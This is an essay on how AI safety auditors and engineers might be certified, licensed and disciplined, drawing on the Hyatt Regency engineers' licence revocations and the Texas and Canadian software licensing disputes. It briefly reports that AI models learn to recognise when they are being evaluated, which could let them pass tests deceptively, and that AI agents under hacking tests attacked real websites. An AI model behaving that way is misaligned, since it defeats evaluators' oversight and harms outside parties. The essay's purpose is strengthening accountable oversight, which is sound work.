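# Certifying AI safety professionals and revoking their certification

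## What certification, licensing and revocation mean, and whom they would cover

Professional certification is a body's statement that a person has met its standard of competence and conduct. Engineers, accountants and physicians have long held certificates, state licences or both, which can be revoked. The people who test and audit artificial intelligence (AI) for safety mostly have neither a certificate nor a licence. Some voluntary certificates exist, but most places don't require one, and an auditor who does the work badly has little formal standing to lose.

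Governments have begun to require audits. Illinois passed an audit law for AI developers in July 2026. Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law "describes a profession that does not exist". In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws, which CIO Dive summarised as rules for the organisations that assess AI systems and a state registry of AI auditors. Recommendations Newsom released in November would go further and make independent testing mandatory from training through to deployment. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

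Six AI firms signed a voluntary accord with the White House in late September covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Desai (2026) pointed out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not specify who is qualified to do the audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She runs an audit firm that sells AI assurance, so she has something to gain from strict entry rules for auditors.

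Irwin (2026) found in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the skills to staff the audits that lawmakers now propose. One Massachusetts bill would require a compliance audit every year and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. UK figures give a rough idea of the field's size. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted over 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, with about 12,500 employees, or some 24 per company, and a gross value added of £1.01 billion in 2024.

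Those figures overstate the supply of auditors, because AI assurance includes every way of measuring and communicating whether an AI system deserves trust. Third-party firms, which can give an independent opinion, make up a relatively small part of the market, and the roadmap also contains a much lower estimate of 161 UK-based assurance firms. The people able to test the most advanced models are probably a small fraction of the 12,500. In October 2026, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates such models, arranged to place a team inside the developer Anthropic. Irwin put the team at six people.

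### Four kinds of standing

A certificate usually comes from a professional association or a private company. For example, a project manager who passes the Project Management Institute's exam can put the letters PMP after her name, and some employers look for them. If the institute withdraws the certificate, she loses the letters and perhaps a job offer. She can still manage projects, because a certificate on its own gives no exclusive right to do the work.

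A licence is permission from the state to do work that a person or firm may not lawfully do without it. American states license physicians through medical boards, and a physician who goes on treating patients after the board has revoked her licence breaks the law. Work that only licensed or registered people may lawfully do is called reserved work. Lawmakers who want to reserve AI auditing would have to consider whom they would shut out. The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that the American justice system used to predict reoffending, and reported racial bias against defendants of colour. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) gives this as an example of an AI audit. ProPublica's reporters needed no permission to do it and would need none under a certification scheme, but a broadly drawn licensing law might stop them from doing the same again.

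Registration is entry on an official list, and lists differ in what they require and in what removal means. A dentist in Britain may not practise until the General Dental Council has checked her qualifications and entered her name, so removal from the register has the same effect as losing a licence. Lobbyists in Washington must also register with Congress, but nobody tests their skill. Where a register is voluntary, someone who is removed may lose little more than the listing. The value of an entry in California's registry of AI auditors will depend on which of these the registry most resembles.

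Accreditation is recognition that an organisation is competent to audit, test or certify others. UKAS, the national accreditation service, grants it in Britain. A medical laboratory that loses its accreditation may be able to stay open, but hospitals that insist on accredited results will send their samples elsewhere. UKAS may also accredit a body that certifies individuals. If that body loses its accreditation, the certificates it has issued are worth less.

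Terminology varies between sources. Some AI proposals use "accrediting" for individual auditors, where "certifying" or "licensing" would be more exact. The UK government describes professional certification as a way for people to develop expertise, and professional registration as an authority's check on the skills they already have.

### Auditors, safety engineers and reviewers

An AI auditor is a person or organisation that checks an AI system or its developer against a standard and reports a conclusion that others rely on. Auditors spend much of their time gathering evidence. According to Verma and colleagues, outside auditors examine datasets, models, technical documents and system logs, and may interview staff. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* lists categories including behavioural tests of a model, checks on its training data and computing power, assessments of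 who should have access to it, and security audits. Few people can do all of this well. The UK government found that technical roles need deep knowledge of complex AI systems, while auditors of a company's governance rely more on leadership and strategy.

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects that some of the most severe risks arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Others depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone cannot assess. This is why the METR team at Anthropic has what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access".

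Evaluators with this kind of access cannot always publish the evidence they rely on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. They could still publish their main conclusions and describe where the redactions mattered, but outside readers cannot retrace the reasoning and have to trust the people who saw the evidence. That is a good practical reason to ask how those people qualified and what they would lose if they got it wrong.

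Regulators, company boards and customers choosing a supplier rely on audit reports. A careless audit can mislead them, and so can a sound one with a narrow scope. Desai warned that customers may take limited findings for an endorsement of the whole system. METR corrected a misunderstanding of this sort in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explaining that it should not be considered to have "audited" OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. Its work on them had consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements.

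A safety engineer usually works for the developer, designing or testing the measures meant to keep an AI system safe. In a typical week she might write tests for dangerous behaviour, run them on the newest version of a model, read transcripts of the failures and fix the filter that failed to block them. Some safety engineers build the sealed environments where colleagues test what a model can do. Managers rely on the test results when they decide whether to release a model, and auditors later rely on the records.

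Failures in safety engineering can do damage before an AI system is released. This year, AI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked business and government websites, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026). Keeping such a test contained is safety engineering, whether or not any engineer was at fault in this case. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders seldom see the results of a company's internal audits and do not regard them as credible or independent. Outsiders would therefore trust a certificate for in-house engineers only if someone other than the employer backed it.

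Reviewers judge safety evidence that other people have produced. They usually review a risk report, in which a developer sets out what harm its model could do and why it considers the safeguards good enough. A reviewer checks the report against the underlying results, asks for anything missing and writes an opinion on whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Boards, regulators and the public treat that opinion as a second check, so they may stop looking for problems after a careless reviewer has endorsed a faulty argument.

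The same outside organisation can both judge a company's documents and test its models. METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in the year before its team moved inside the company. A certificate that covered "AI safety" in general would not distinguish between these two kinds of work, and someone good at one might be poor at the other.

Most of the people whom bad work would hurt are not clients of these professionals. Miriam Vogel, head of the organisation EqualAI, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that most people encounter AI through banks, social media platforms, news organisations and other companies that use systems built elsewhere. Those people do not choose the auditor and may never see the report. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an advocacy group in Washington, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026)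 that a poorly constructed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

### Grounds for discipline and the ladder of sanctions

The reasons for disciplining a professional fall into three families: incompetence, misconduct and conflict of interest.

Incompetence is a lack of the skill or care that the work demands. AI models are learning to recognise when someone is evaluating them, as the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios. An auditor who declares a model harmless without checking whether it behaved well only because it recognised the test may have failed at a basic part of the job. This is still uncertain because a charge of incompetence needs a standard to measure the work against, and Verma and colleagues list the lack of standard tools and metrics among the field's main difficulties. Many professions also separate ordinary mistakes from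 gross negligence, a much more serious departure from a professional's duty, though its definition varies among statutes and courts.

Misconduct means being dishonest or breaching a duty, regardless of how skilled the person is. A safety engineer who records a test as passed when nobody ran it has committed misconduct, even if the model later turns out to be safe.

A conflict of interest is a financial, employment or other tie that would bias a professional's judgement or reasonably appear to do so. Desai gives the example of a firm that evaluates safety controls it helped to design. Some ties are forbidden outright, while others are an offence only if the auditor hides them or fails to step aside when necessary.

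Some of the pressure on auditors comes from the way they win access and contracts, so revoking certificates will not remove it. Even an auditor with a spotless record feels it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's state assembly, told the reporter of the Lost Coast Outpost article that evaluators speak of having to be careful because "we want them to let us back in".

Sanctions usually range in severity so that a panel can match the penalty to the fault. The mildest is a private warning, which stays on file and counts against the person if the problem recurs. A public reprimand leaves the person free to work, but clients can learn what happened. Fines and conditions are more severe. A panel may order retraining, require a supervisor to countersign reports, or limit the kinds of audit the person may take on. Suspension removes certified or licensed standing for a time, and revocation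 ends it. A bar is more severe still and forbids the person to work in a regulated role or firm, which can rule out even a junior post under somebody else's signature. Reinstatement, the return to certified or licensed standing, may be possible after suspension, revocation or a bar, but is seldom automatic.

A private certifier cannot always impose sanctions as severe as a state board's. State boards take their powers from statute, while a voluntary body has only the powers its members accepted when they joined. A member facing a fine can often resign and keep working. If her certification is then revoked, she loses a credential and some reputation, which may be a serious loss if clients insist on certified auditors but a trivial one otherwise.

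### Disciplining a person and disciplining a firm

American proposals for AI auditing have mostly dealt with organisations, usually called independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO would be officially designated or licensed to assess AI systems or developers, and would employ the individual evaluators. But particular people produce each report, and a scheme that covers only the firm or only the person leaves an obvious way to evade it.

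Suppose a firm wants to keep a large client, so it gives its lead auditor half the time she needs and presses her to soften a finding, and she signs. If the regulator punishes only the firm, she can resign with a clean record and take the same habits to a competitor. If a certification body punishes only her, the firm can replace her with someone easier to pressure and keep the client. She was responsible for signing, but the firm was responsible for the budget, the deadline and the pressure, which retraining her will not change.

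The proof required also differs between people and firms. To discipline a person, a panel generally has to establish what she did and what she knew or should have known, which is hard when twenty people contributed to one audit. This is easier if the rules require one named person to sign for the whole audit. To discipline a firm, it can be enough to show that its procedures for supervising work or catching conflicts of interest were inadequate, regardless of which employees were involved.

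An in-house safety engineer also answers to her employer, which can dismiss her without finding her unfit for the profession. Revocation affects more than that one job because it stays on her record when she applies for the next, so someone with no stake in the dispute should decide whether to revoke her certification.

The penalties also affect different people. Revocation can end one person's career, whereas closing a firm hurts employees who did nothing wrong and clients halfway through an audit. Because the field is so small, there may be nobody to take over the firm's work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November, including METR, which was already working inside Anthropic. If a regulator withdrew METR's standing, two leading developers would lose an assessor at once. Barring one METR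 evaluator would disrupt them far less.

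## The Hyatt Regency collapse and two engineers who lost their licences

In 1981, two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell into a crowded lobby. In January 1986, Missouri's engineering board revoked the licences of the structural engineers Daniel Duncan, who had done the design work, and Jack Gillum, who had signed for it. The board also revoked the certificate that allowed their firm to practise. An appeal court then explained why both engineers and the firm had to answer for the failure.

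### How an American engineer gets a licence

Each US state licenses its own engineers, under slightly different rules. A candidate usually starts with an approved engineering degree and the Fundamentals of Engineering exam, which has 110 multiple-choice questions according to IEEE's *PE Certification*. She then works for four years, typically under a licensed engineer who must verify her experience. NSPE, the national society of professional engineers, lists those four years as a requirement in every state. She then takes a second exam in her own branch of engineering, and the state board decides whether to license her. Engineers in Florida renew their licences every two years and complete 18 hours of further training in between, including an hour on ethics, according to the Florida Board of Professional Engineers' *Why Become a Licensed Engineer?*.

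A licensed engineer stamps her drawings with a personal seal. In the two engineers' appeal, *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors*, Judge Smith (1988) explained that Missouri law treated the seal as equal to a signature. An engineer who sealed any plan took responsibility for the whole engineering project, unless she attached a signed statement disclaiming particular documents. It was a crime for her to seal plans she had neither prepared nor personally supervised. Unlicensed assistants could do engineering work, but a licensed engineer had to direct and check it. A company could offer engineering services only if it put a registered engineer in charge of them, a role often called "responsible charge". These rules made it possible to identify one person who was answerable for a building.

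Missouri exempted full-time employees of manufacturers from licensing when they worked on their employer's own products, so the board had no licence to revoke. If a state copied that exemption into a licensing law for AI, the law would not cover most of the safety engineers who work for developers. Most software engineers are also unlicensed, despite an attempt to bring them into the licensing system.

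### How the walkways failed

Three suspended walkways crossed the atrium of the hotel's main lobby at the second, third and fourth floors, with the fourth-floor walkway directly above the second-floor one. On the evening of 17 July 1981, about a year after the hotel opened, those two walkways fell on people attending a dance. The city's mayor asked the National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory, to find the cause. Its report, *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues, 1982), counted 113 dead and 186 injured. The appeal court later gave the number of deaths as 114.

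Each walkway rested on three hollow steel box beams, with a vertical rod through each end. A nut and washer underneath transferred the beam's weight to the rod. In the original drawings, a single rod ran from the roof through the fourth-floor beam and down to the second-floor beam. The steel fabricator, Havens, found this awkward to make and proposed two shorter rods, one to hang the fourth-floor beam from the roof and another to hang the second-floor beam from the fourth-floor beam.

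The effect is easy to calculate. One span of walkway weighed about 16,500 pounds, and the designers had to allow for roughly 24,100 pounds of people on it, which makes 40,600 pounds. Each beam carried the equivalent of one span, half from either side, and its two rods shared the load. So each connection between a beam and a rod had to support about 20,300 pounds. With a continuous rod, this was true on both floors, because each beam passed its own load straight to the rod. With two rods, the fourth-floor connection had to hold up the second-floor walkway as well:

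20,300 + 20,300 = 40,600 pounds

The investigators' figure is 40,700, which allows for small differences between spans. The situation is similar to two people hanging from a rope. If the lower one lets go and grabs the other's ankles, the rope carries the same weight, but the upper person's hands have to hold both of them.

Building codes also require a margin of safety. Marshall and colleagues multiplied the design load by 1.67, the lowest safety factor that could apply, to find how strong a connection should have been. They then estimated its actual strength by building copies and loading them until they failed.

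| Fourth-floor connection | One continuous rod | Two rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load | 20,300 lb | 40,700 lb |
| Strength expected under the code | 33,900 lb | 68,000 lb |
| Estimated real strength | 20,500 lb | 18,600 lb |
| Real strength as a share of expected | 60% | 27% |

Smith gives 31 per cent for the finished connection, but in the federal report that figure is the load at the time of the collapse as a share of the expected strength. To work out the load, the investigators weighed the wreckage and concluded from a television crew's videotape that at most 63 people were on the two walkways. The most heavily loaded connection was carrying up to 21,400 pounds. The walkways themselves accounted for 18,900 of that, so the structure could barely support its own weight.

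Marshall and colleagues concluded that the original connections would have survived that evening's load but would still have violated the building code. They found that neither poor materials nor bad workmanship had played a significant part and that the dancing had added very little force, so the fault was in the engineering.

### What Gillum and Duncan did

Gillum was president of the firm, G.C.E. International, and his seal was on the structural drawings. Duncan, his employee, ran the project from day to day. He testified that he had meant Havens to design the connections between the beams and the rods. But his drawings did not show this, and they left out the loads Havens would have needed. Havens reasonably assumed the connection design was finished, so nobody designed the connections properly.

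Duncan had several chances to notice the problem. A technician at G.C.E. asked him about the change to two rods, and he replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". One of the architects asked whether the new arrangement was sound, and Duncan said yes without having done the necessary calculations. Havens then sent its shop drawings, the detailed plans a fabricator uses to cut and weld the steel. G.C.E.'s procedures called for a detailed check of connections like these, but the firm approved the drawings without one.

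The last chance came when the atrium roof collapsed during construction because of poor building work. The owner paid G.C.E. an extra fee to recheck the design of the entire atrium, and Gillum promised he would "personally look at every connection in the hotel". The firm reported it had checked the walkways and found them satisfactory, but it had checked only the roof steel.

### From complaint to revocation

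The board filed its complaint on 3 February 1984, two and a half years after the collapse, according to court papers listed in *The Hyatt Horror* (Pfatteicher, 2000). A separate state tribunal, the Administrative Hearing Commission, judged the case, hearing 27 days of evidence and issuing a 442-page decision in November 1985. The commission found Duncan guilty of gross negligence, and of misconduct for assuring the architects that a connection was safe when he didn't know whether it was. It found Gillum guilty of gross negligence, misconduct and unprofessional conduct, and held the firm responsible for what both men had done.

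The case then went back to the board to choose the penalty. The board revoked all three certificates on 22 January 1986. A trial court upheld the decision, and so did the Missouri Court of Appeals in January 1988, six and a half years after the collapse.

The commission had made 180 numbered findings of fact, and the engineers challenged only five of them. They mainly disputed what the law had required them to do.

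The engineers won on one point. The commission had found Gillum guilty of misconduct over the atrium recheck that the firm never completed. Smith agreed that the evidence fully supported this finding, but reversed it because the board had not included the charge in its complaint. The revocation stood on the other grounds.

### The test for gross negligence

Missouri's statute allowed the board to discipline an engineer for gross negligence but did not define it. Ordinary negligence meant failing to use the care that the circumstances required. Courts in Iowa and Wisconsin had treated gross negligence as an extreme case of the same fault, while courts in Oregon and New Mexico had treated it as a different kind of fault that involved the person's state of mind. The commission took the second view and defined gross negligence as an act or course of conduct that shows "a conscious indifference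 to a professional duty", and the appeal court approved this definition.

Under this test, the commission could infer Duncan's indifference from his conduct as a whole, so the board did not need him to admit it. One missed check might have been an oversight, but he had missed the problem in the drawings, the rod change, the shop drawings and the recheck.

The danger also counted against him. The walkway hung over the place where guests gathered, and if one connection failed, the whole walkway would fall. Smith held that an engineer owes care in proportion to the harm the design could do, so a lapse that would be mere inadvertence on a harmless structure could amount to conscious indifference on this one.

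One of the engineers' errors was to specify rods of ordinary steel where the design needed high-strength steel. They objected that this error had not caused the collapse, since the rods never broke. The court answered that the board did not have to prove any damage. Gillum and Duncan had breached their duty when their design went into the building, and the board could have disciplined them even if the walkways had stayed up. Rechtien (2014), an engineer and lawyer, suspects in *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* that the scale of the disaster influenced the court all the same, and his suspicion seems reasonable. The principle is still valuable for AI auditing, because a certification body needs to be able to act before a catastrophe.

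Missouri's test also protects professionals who make ordinary mistakes. In *Mark M. Tendai, M.D., Appellant v. Missouri State Board of Registration*, the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2005 on an obstetrician who had not referred a patient to a specialist in high-risk pregnancies. The court held that the medical board had proved the doctor was negligent but not grossly negligent, and the board had no authority to discipline a doctor for a single act of ordinary negligence.

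### Why delegating the check was no defence

Gillum's main defence was that engineers customarily left the design of connections to the fabricator. He testified that he had no authority over the fabricator's employees and so could not accept responsibility for their drawings. STRUCTURE magazine's *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered* (2016) confirms that engineers around Kansas City usually delegated the design of most typical steel connections to fabricators. Havens, the fabricator, also employed engineers who could have designed the connections.

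The court rejected the defence because a custom cannot override a statute. Gillum could have let Havens design the connections, but he would still have been responsible for them. He could also have disclaimed responsibility for the shop drawings in writing, but he didn't. Smith pointed out that the fabricator's employees were exempt from licensing. If Gillum had been able to pass his duty to them, nobody the board could discipline would have been responsible for the part of the building that failed. Paul Munger, who chaired the board, later said that responsibility at the Hyatt had been delegated "but not really picked up", according to ENR's *Paul Munger, Hyatt Walkway Collapse Investigator and Design License Arbiter, Dies*.

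Gillum also argued that the board could not discipline him for Duncan's failings. He cited cases in which courts had refused to penalise estate agents for what their employees did. The court replied that discipline was meant to protect the public and that Missouri's engineering statute, unlike the laws in those cases, placed the duty on the engineer who sealed the plans. Gillum was also at fault himself, because he had sealed a crucial drawing without reviewing it or making sure that anyone else had.

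The firm lost its certificate because of what its employees did, mainly Gillum, whom it had put in charge of its engineering in Missouri. Rechtien notes that the court treated the firm's failure to do a check required by its own rules as proof of negligence, and he warns that a policy nobody follows may be worse than no policy. An AI audit firm could wrongly conclude that it should write down as few procedures as possible. A certification body could prevent that by setting a minimum that every firm must adopt.

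Many engineers disliked the outcome. Pfatteicher cites press reports including one headlined "Hyatt ruling rocks engineers" and another about New York engineers who attacked the decision.

### What happened in other states

An engineering licence is valid only in the state that issued it, so Missouri's order did not stop either man from practising elsewhere. Other states acted later and at different times, as the orders collected in the Wisconsin Department of Regulation & Licensing's *Access to the Public Records of the Reports of Decisions* show. Alabama revoked Gillum's registration in June 1986, relying on the Missouri decision and transcript. Colorado suspended both men that November under an emergency power, citing public safety, although ten months had passed since the Missouri revocation. Colorado had first registered Duncan in October 1981, three months after the walkways fell.

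Gillum surrendered his Colorado registration in 1987 and agreed not to reapply for five years. In 1988 he gave up his Wisconsin registration on terms that allowed the board to block a new application without a hearing. If one state's revocation had applied in every state, there would have been no delay between Missouri's decision and the loss of his other registrations, but a mistaken decision would have done more damage. Colorado allowed for the possibility of a mistake by agreeing that Gillum could reapply immediately if he overturned Missouri's findings on appeal.

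Engineers who lost their licences could still work in the industry. Missouri's rules allowed people without a licence to do engineering under a licensed engineer's supervision, so revocation mainly took away the right to seal drawings and take charge of projects. In late 1986, Colorado's board addressed its order to Duncan at G.C.E. in St Louis and to Gillum at KKBNA, a company in Wheat Ridge, Colorado, though the addresses are weak evidence of what either man did there.

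Prosecutors never brought criminal charges over the collapse, according to EBSCO's *Hyatt Regency walkway collapse*. The American Society of Civil Engineers, a voluntary body, ran a separate disciplinary case against Gillum. The engineering newsletter EC reports that he later accepted responsibility in public and spent years speaking to students and engineers about the disaster. Pfatteicher also lists a 1994 petition to California's board to reinstate a revoked licence, which suggests that at least one of the men tried to return to practice.

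### How far the comparison with AI testing holds

The federal investigators could settle how strong the connections were because steel does not behave differently when tested. An AI model might behave differently if it recognises the test, so an investigator who repeats an auditor's work could get the same reassuring result without knowing whether it was right. Repeating the work may also be impossible if the developer has since changed the model or its safeguards. AI testing also has no agreed figure, like the 68,000 pounds, that a safe system has to reach.

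But the difference is smaller than it appears. The standard steel manual did not include the Hyatt connection's design, and Marshall and colleagues wrote that nobody could be reasonably certain of its strength without test data or a validated model. Duncan had neither when he told the architect it was safe. A panel could have faulted him for that the same day, before anyone had tested a copy of the connection.

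Much of the case against the two men was of this kind, and a panel could use the records of an AI audit to settle similar charges. If an auditor reports that she tested the final version of a model, but the logs show she tested only an earlier one, the panel can discipline her without deciding how dangerous the model is.

An auditor who ran every test she reported but chose poor ones would be much harder to judge. Missouri had a building code and a statute that fixed the engineer's duty, so Smith saw no need for expert testimony about acceptable practice. An AI panel would depend on such testimony, and the experts might disagree about what a competent tester would have tried. The custom of the field, which the Missouri court set aside, could be the best evidence available. Under Missouri's test, an honest auditor who used the common methods of her time would probably keep her certificate,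 even if the model later caused serious harm.

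## The attempt to license software engineers

In June 1998, the Texas Board of Professional Engineers voted to license software engineers, which no other American state had done. When an advisory panel asked why, the board's representatives answered, "To assure the public safety." A national exam followed in 2013, but so few people took it that the examiners dropped it in 2019. Most people who wrote safety-critical software, whose failure can injure or kill, had never needed a licence.

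### Texas goes first

Since 1937, Texans had needed a licence to use "engineer" as a professional title. The state licensing board had no software exam in 1998, so it relied on a waiver, described in *Texas Licensing of Software Engineers* (Bagert, 2002). Applicants with at least 12 or 16 years' experience, depending on their degree, could skip both of the usual engineering exams, but they needed endorsements from more licensed engineers, and the board looked at their records more closely. Bagert, who served on the board's advisory committee, became the first licensed software engineer in the country.

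In May 2002 he found 44 of them on the board's website. Texas eventually licensed more than 60 on the basis of their experience (Wittliff, 2012, *Finally, a PE Path for Software Engineers*). The board closed that route in 2006, and until 2013 applicants had to take an exam in another branch of engineering (NSPE, 2018).

Kennedy and Vardi (2002), two computer scientists at Rice University in Texas, wrote in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* that licensing had had "practically no effect". In four years, not one student had asked them about it. They had been sceptical from the start and were relying on conversations with students and graduates, but the total of 44 licences, in a state where IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments all employed software engineers, also suggests that licensing had little effect. Rice did, however, rename its "software engineering" course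 "software construction".

### Why the ACM withdrew

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, two professional bodies, had worked together since 1993 on how software engineering should develop as a profession. Then Texas asked them to help set the standard for its licensing exams. The ACM's council voted in May 1999 to oppose licensing as premature. In June 2000 the ACM left their joint committee because it thought the committee was becoming preoccupied with the Texas request (ACM 2002). The IEEE Computer Society later helped develop the national exam.

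The ACM doubted that anyone knew what to test. It argued in *Not Now, Not Like This* that programs had no equivalent of a building code, so nobody could sign off a program's design the way a structural engineer signs off a building's. An IEEE committee was trying to write down a "body of knowledge" for software engineering. Safety-critical systems were the main reason for wanting a licence, but Knight and Leveson (2002), who had led an ACM task force on such systems, pointed out in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* that the committee had explicitly left out the special knowledge these systems require.

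The council also feared that licences would falsely reassure the public. It expected people to read a licence as an authoritative statement that the holder could produce reliable software, and it thought the field was too immature for anyone to guarantee that. Even helping to write the exam might suggest that the ACM knew how to keep the public safe.

Every candidate first had to pass the Fundamentals of Engineering exam, which covered chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. Knight and Leveson argued that studying these would leave little time for computing. They also doubted that multiple-choice questions could measure skill with safety-critical software. The examiners had adopted that format because candidates brought legal challenges over subjective marking. Updating an exam typically took three years, so a software exam would be out of date most of the time.

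Knight and Leveson's last worry was that licensing could expose software engineers to malpractice suits. American courts had refused to hear such claims because software engineering was not a licensed profession. If it became one, juries and insurers might end up deciding what counted as good engineering. Liability would be a real burden for engineers, though a patient injured by faulty software might welcome the chance to sue.

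### The case for a licence

The best-known advocate of licensing was David Parnas, a software engineering professor in Canada. In *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada* (2002), he compared software with medicine. Most patients cannot judge whether a doctor is competent, and incompetent doctors can do great harm, so a regulator checks doctors' qualifications and can stop them from practising. He thought the same conditions now applied to software.

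To get around the dispute over knowledge, Parnas (2021) later argued in *Software Engineering* that the profession should define itself by a "body of capabilities", a list of things its members must be able to do. He reasoned that much of what programmers know concerns particular tools and goes out of date within a few years, whereas the ability to apply a few basic principles lasts. Such a list seems a better basis for an exam, but he acknowledged that the field had not agreed on one either.

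Philip Laplante, who chaired the committee that wrote the national exam, had opposed licensing as late as 2005. He changed his mind partly because he read about similar fights in the history of American medical licensing. In *Licensing Professional Software Engineers*, Laplante (2014) responded to the complaint that the fundamentals exam covered unfamiliar topics. He wrote that these topics were a small part of the exam and that candidates could learn them in a review course. He added that some were useful, such as fluid mechanics for someone writing software for a water treatment plant.

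Supporters claimed little for the software exam itself. Mitchell Thornton, of IEEE's licensing committee, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Licensing Software Engineers Is in the Works* that it would test basic knowledge rather than mastery. Knight and Leveson had already predicted that a test of minimal competence would do little to improve the quality of safety-critical software.

### An exam with 81 candidates

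The exam was open-book and had 80 multiple-choice questions, which candidates had eight hours to answer. Twelve people took it in April 2013 and six passed. NCEES, the national council that runs engineering exams for the state boards, counted 81 candidates over the first five sittings, or about 16 a year. For April 2018, 19 registered. The council's rules require a review when an exam attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates twice in a row. In February 2018, its directors voted to end the software exam after the April 2019 sitting.

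IEEE-USA InSight partly blamed the fundamentals exam, which many competent software engineers had not studied for. That probably kept some people away, but most software engineers had no reason to take either exam.

### The industrial exemption

American states generally require a licence from engineers who offer their services directly to the public, but most exempt those who work for a company. This industrial exemption also covered manufacturers' employees in Missouri at the time of the Hyatt case. The Texas Engineering Practice Act exempts a company's full-time staff when they research, develop or design its products, and it expressly counts software as a product. A manufacturer's employee who writes the software for an insulin pump needs no licence, but a freelancer who offers to do the same work for the public may need one.

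Laplante wrote in 2014 that 40 states required "certain software engineers" to be licensed, but he expected very few people to need a licence. Knight and Leveson estimated that virtually everyone who designed or wrote safety-critical software would be exempt. Parnas concluded that progress on licensing hardly mattered without what he called demand-side legislation, a law that lets only licensed professionals provide certain services or products.

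Kennedy and Vardi's reason for treating companies differently was that a corporation can tell a professional from a charlatan. But that ability mainly protects the company. A patient wearing an insulin pump did not choose the programmer and has to trust the manufacturer's judgement. An article published by IEEE EMBS, IEEE's society for biomedical engineers, quoted a legal scholar who asked why a state would license florists but not engineers whose negligence can kill. He estimated that around 80 per cent of American engineers do not pursue a licence.

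The exemption has been hard to remove. NSPE (2014) wants states to phase it out. Ontario passed a repeal in 2013 but restored the exemption within months. Texas has a less drastic option. Its statute lets the board require a licensed engineer's seal on particular products if public safety makes it necessary, so the board could require one for a single dangerous kind of software without affecting other programmers.

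### Canada's fight over a job title

Canada regulates the word "engineer" much more strictly. According to Engineers Canada's *Use of professional title and designations*, an unlicensed person in most provinces may not use the title "software engineer", even if her employer gave it to her. The document suggests alternatives such as "software specialist" and "data scientist". On that reading, an unlicensed "AI safety engineer" in most of Canada would need a different job title.

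The profession has registered software engineers since 1999, and by 2002 Ontario had licensed about 300. That was many more than Texas had, but Parnas was unhappy with the result. Most of the 300 had trained in related fields such as electrical engineering, and many lacked the computer science he considered essential. It was also unclear which software projects a licensed engineer had to control. Protecting a title doesn't settle that, because a company can often give its programmers another title and have them do the same work.

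Alberta's engineering regulator, APEGA, went to court to stop two technology companies from calling their staff software engineers. Only three people at the two companies held its permits. In November 2023 a judge refused the injunction and held that the others were not practising engineering, according to Mondaq's *Software engineer an industry norm or a professional designation*. The provincial government had already introduced a bill to let people without APEGA permits use the title. Technology companies said they needed the title to attract skilled workers, while APEGA said protecting it was vital to public safety, according to Engineers Canada's *Alberta government proposes expansion to software engineer title*.

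The bill took effect on 7 December 2023, and APEGA appealed the ruling the next day. The Court of Appeal dismissed the case in 2024 because the new law had settled the dispute. APEGA (2024) understands the exemption to cover only "software engineer", but CBA Alberta's *Bill 7*, a summary by the province's bar association, describes it as also covering similar titles. It is therefore uncertain whether the exemption covers "AI safety engineer".

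Canadian regulators also want a role in AI. Engineers Canada's *Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, and Data Science* (2026) holds that a licensed human must do any engineering work that uses AI as a tool and must verify what the tool produces. This makes someone answerable for a bridge designed with AI, but it is less useful for deciding who is fit to test the AI model itself.

### What licensing does to engineers' pay

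A licence can protect the public, but it can also raise prices by keeping competitors out. In *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on their Labor Market*, Hur, Kleiner and Wang (2014) scored each US state's rules for licensing engineers on exams, experience, continuing education and other requirements. They compared the scores with the wages and hours of civil, electrical and industrial engineers in a national survey from 2001 to 2012, and found that licensing had only a small influence on either.

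Their economic model suggests a reason. If an exam admits fewer engineers, each one has less competition and can charge more. But if unlicensed engineers can do most of the same work, wages stay close to what an open market would pay. This is consistent with the industrial exemption, which lets many engineers work without a licence. In 2012, about 31 per cent of civil engineers and 9 per cent of electrical engineers held one.

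The effect may also look small partly because of the data. The survey did not record who held a licence, so Hur and colleagues compared everyone covered by a state's rules, which they warn understates the effect. They also studied wages and hours, not the quality of the engineering, so their results do not show whether licensing made products safer. If only licensed people could audit AI systems, unlicensed competitors could not hold fees down as they seem to in engineering.

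### Which obstacles apply to AI safety work

Under the industrial exemption, most safety engineers at AI developers would not need a licence. Lawmakers could end the exemption for these engineers, or they could require a licensed person to approve specific decisions, such as the release of a model, much as an engineer seals a building's plans. The second option would require far fewer licences.

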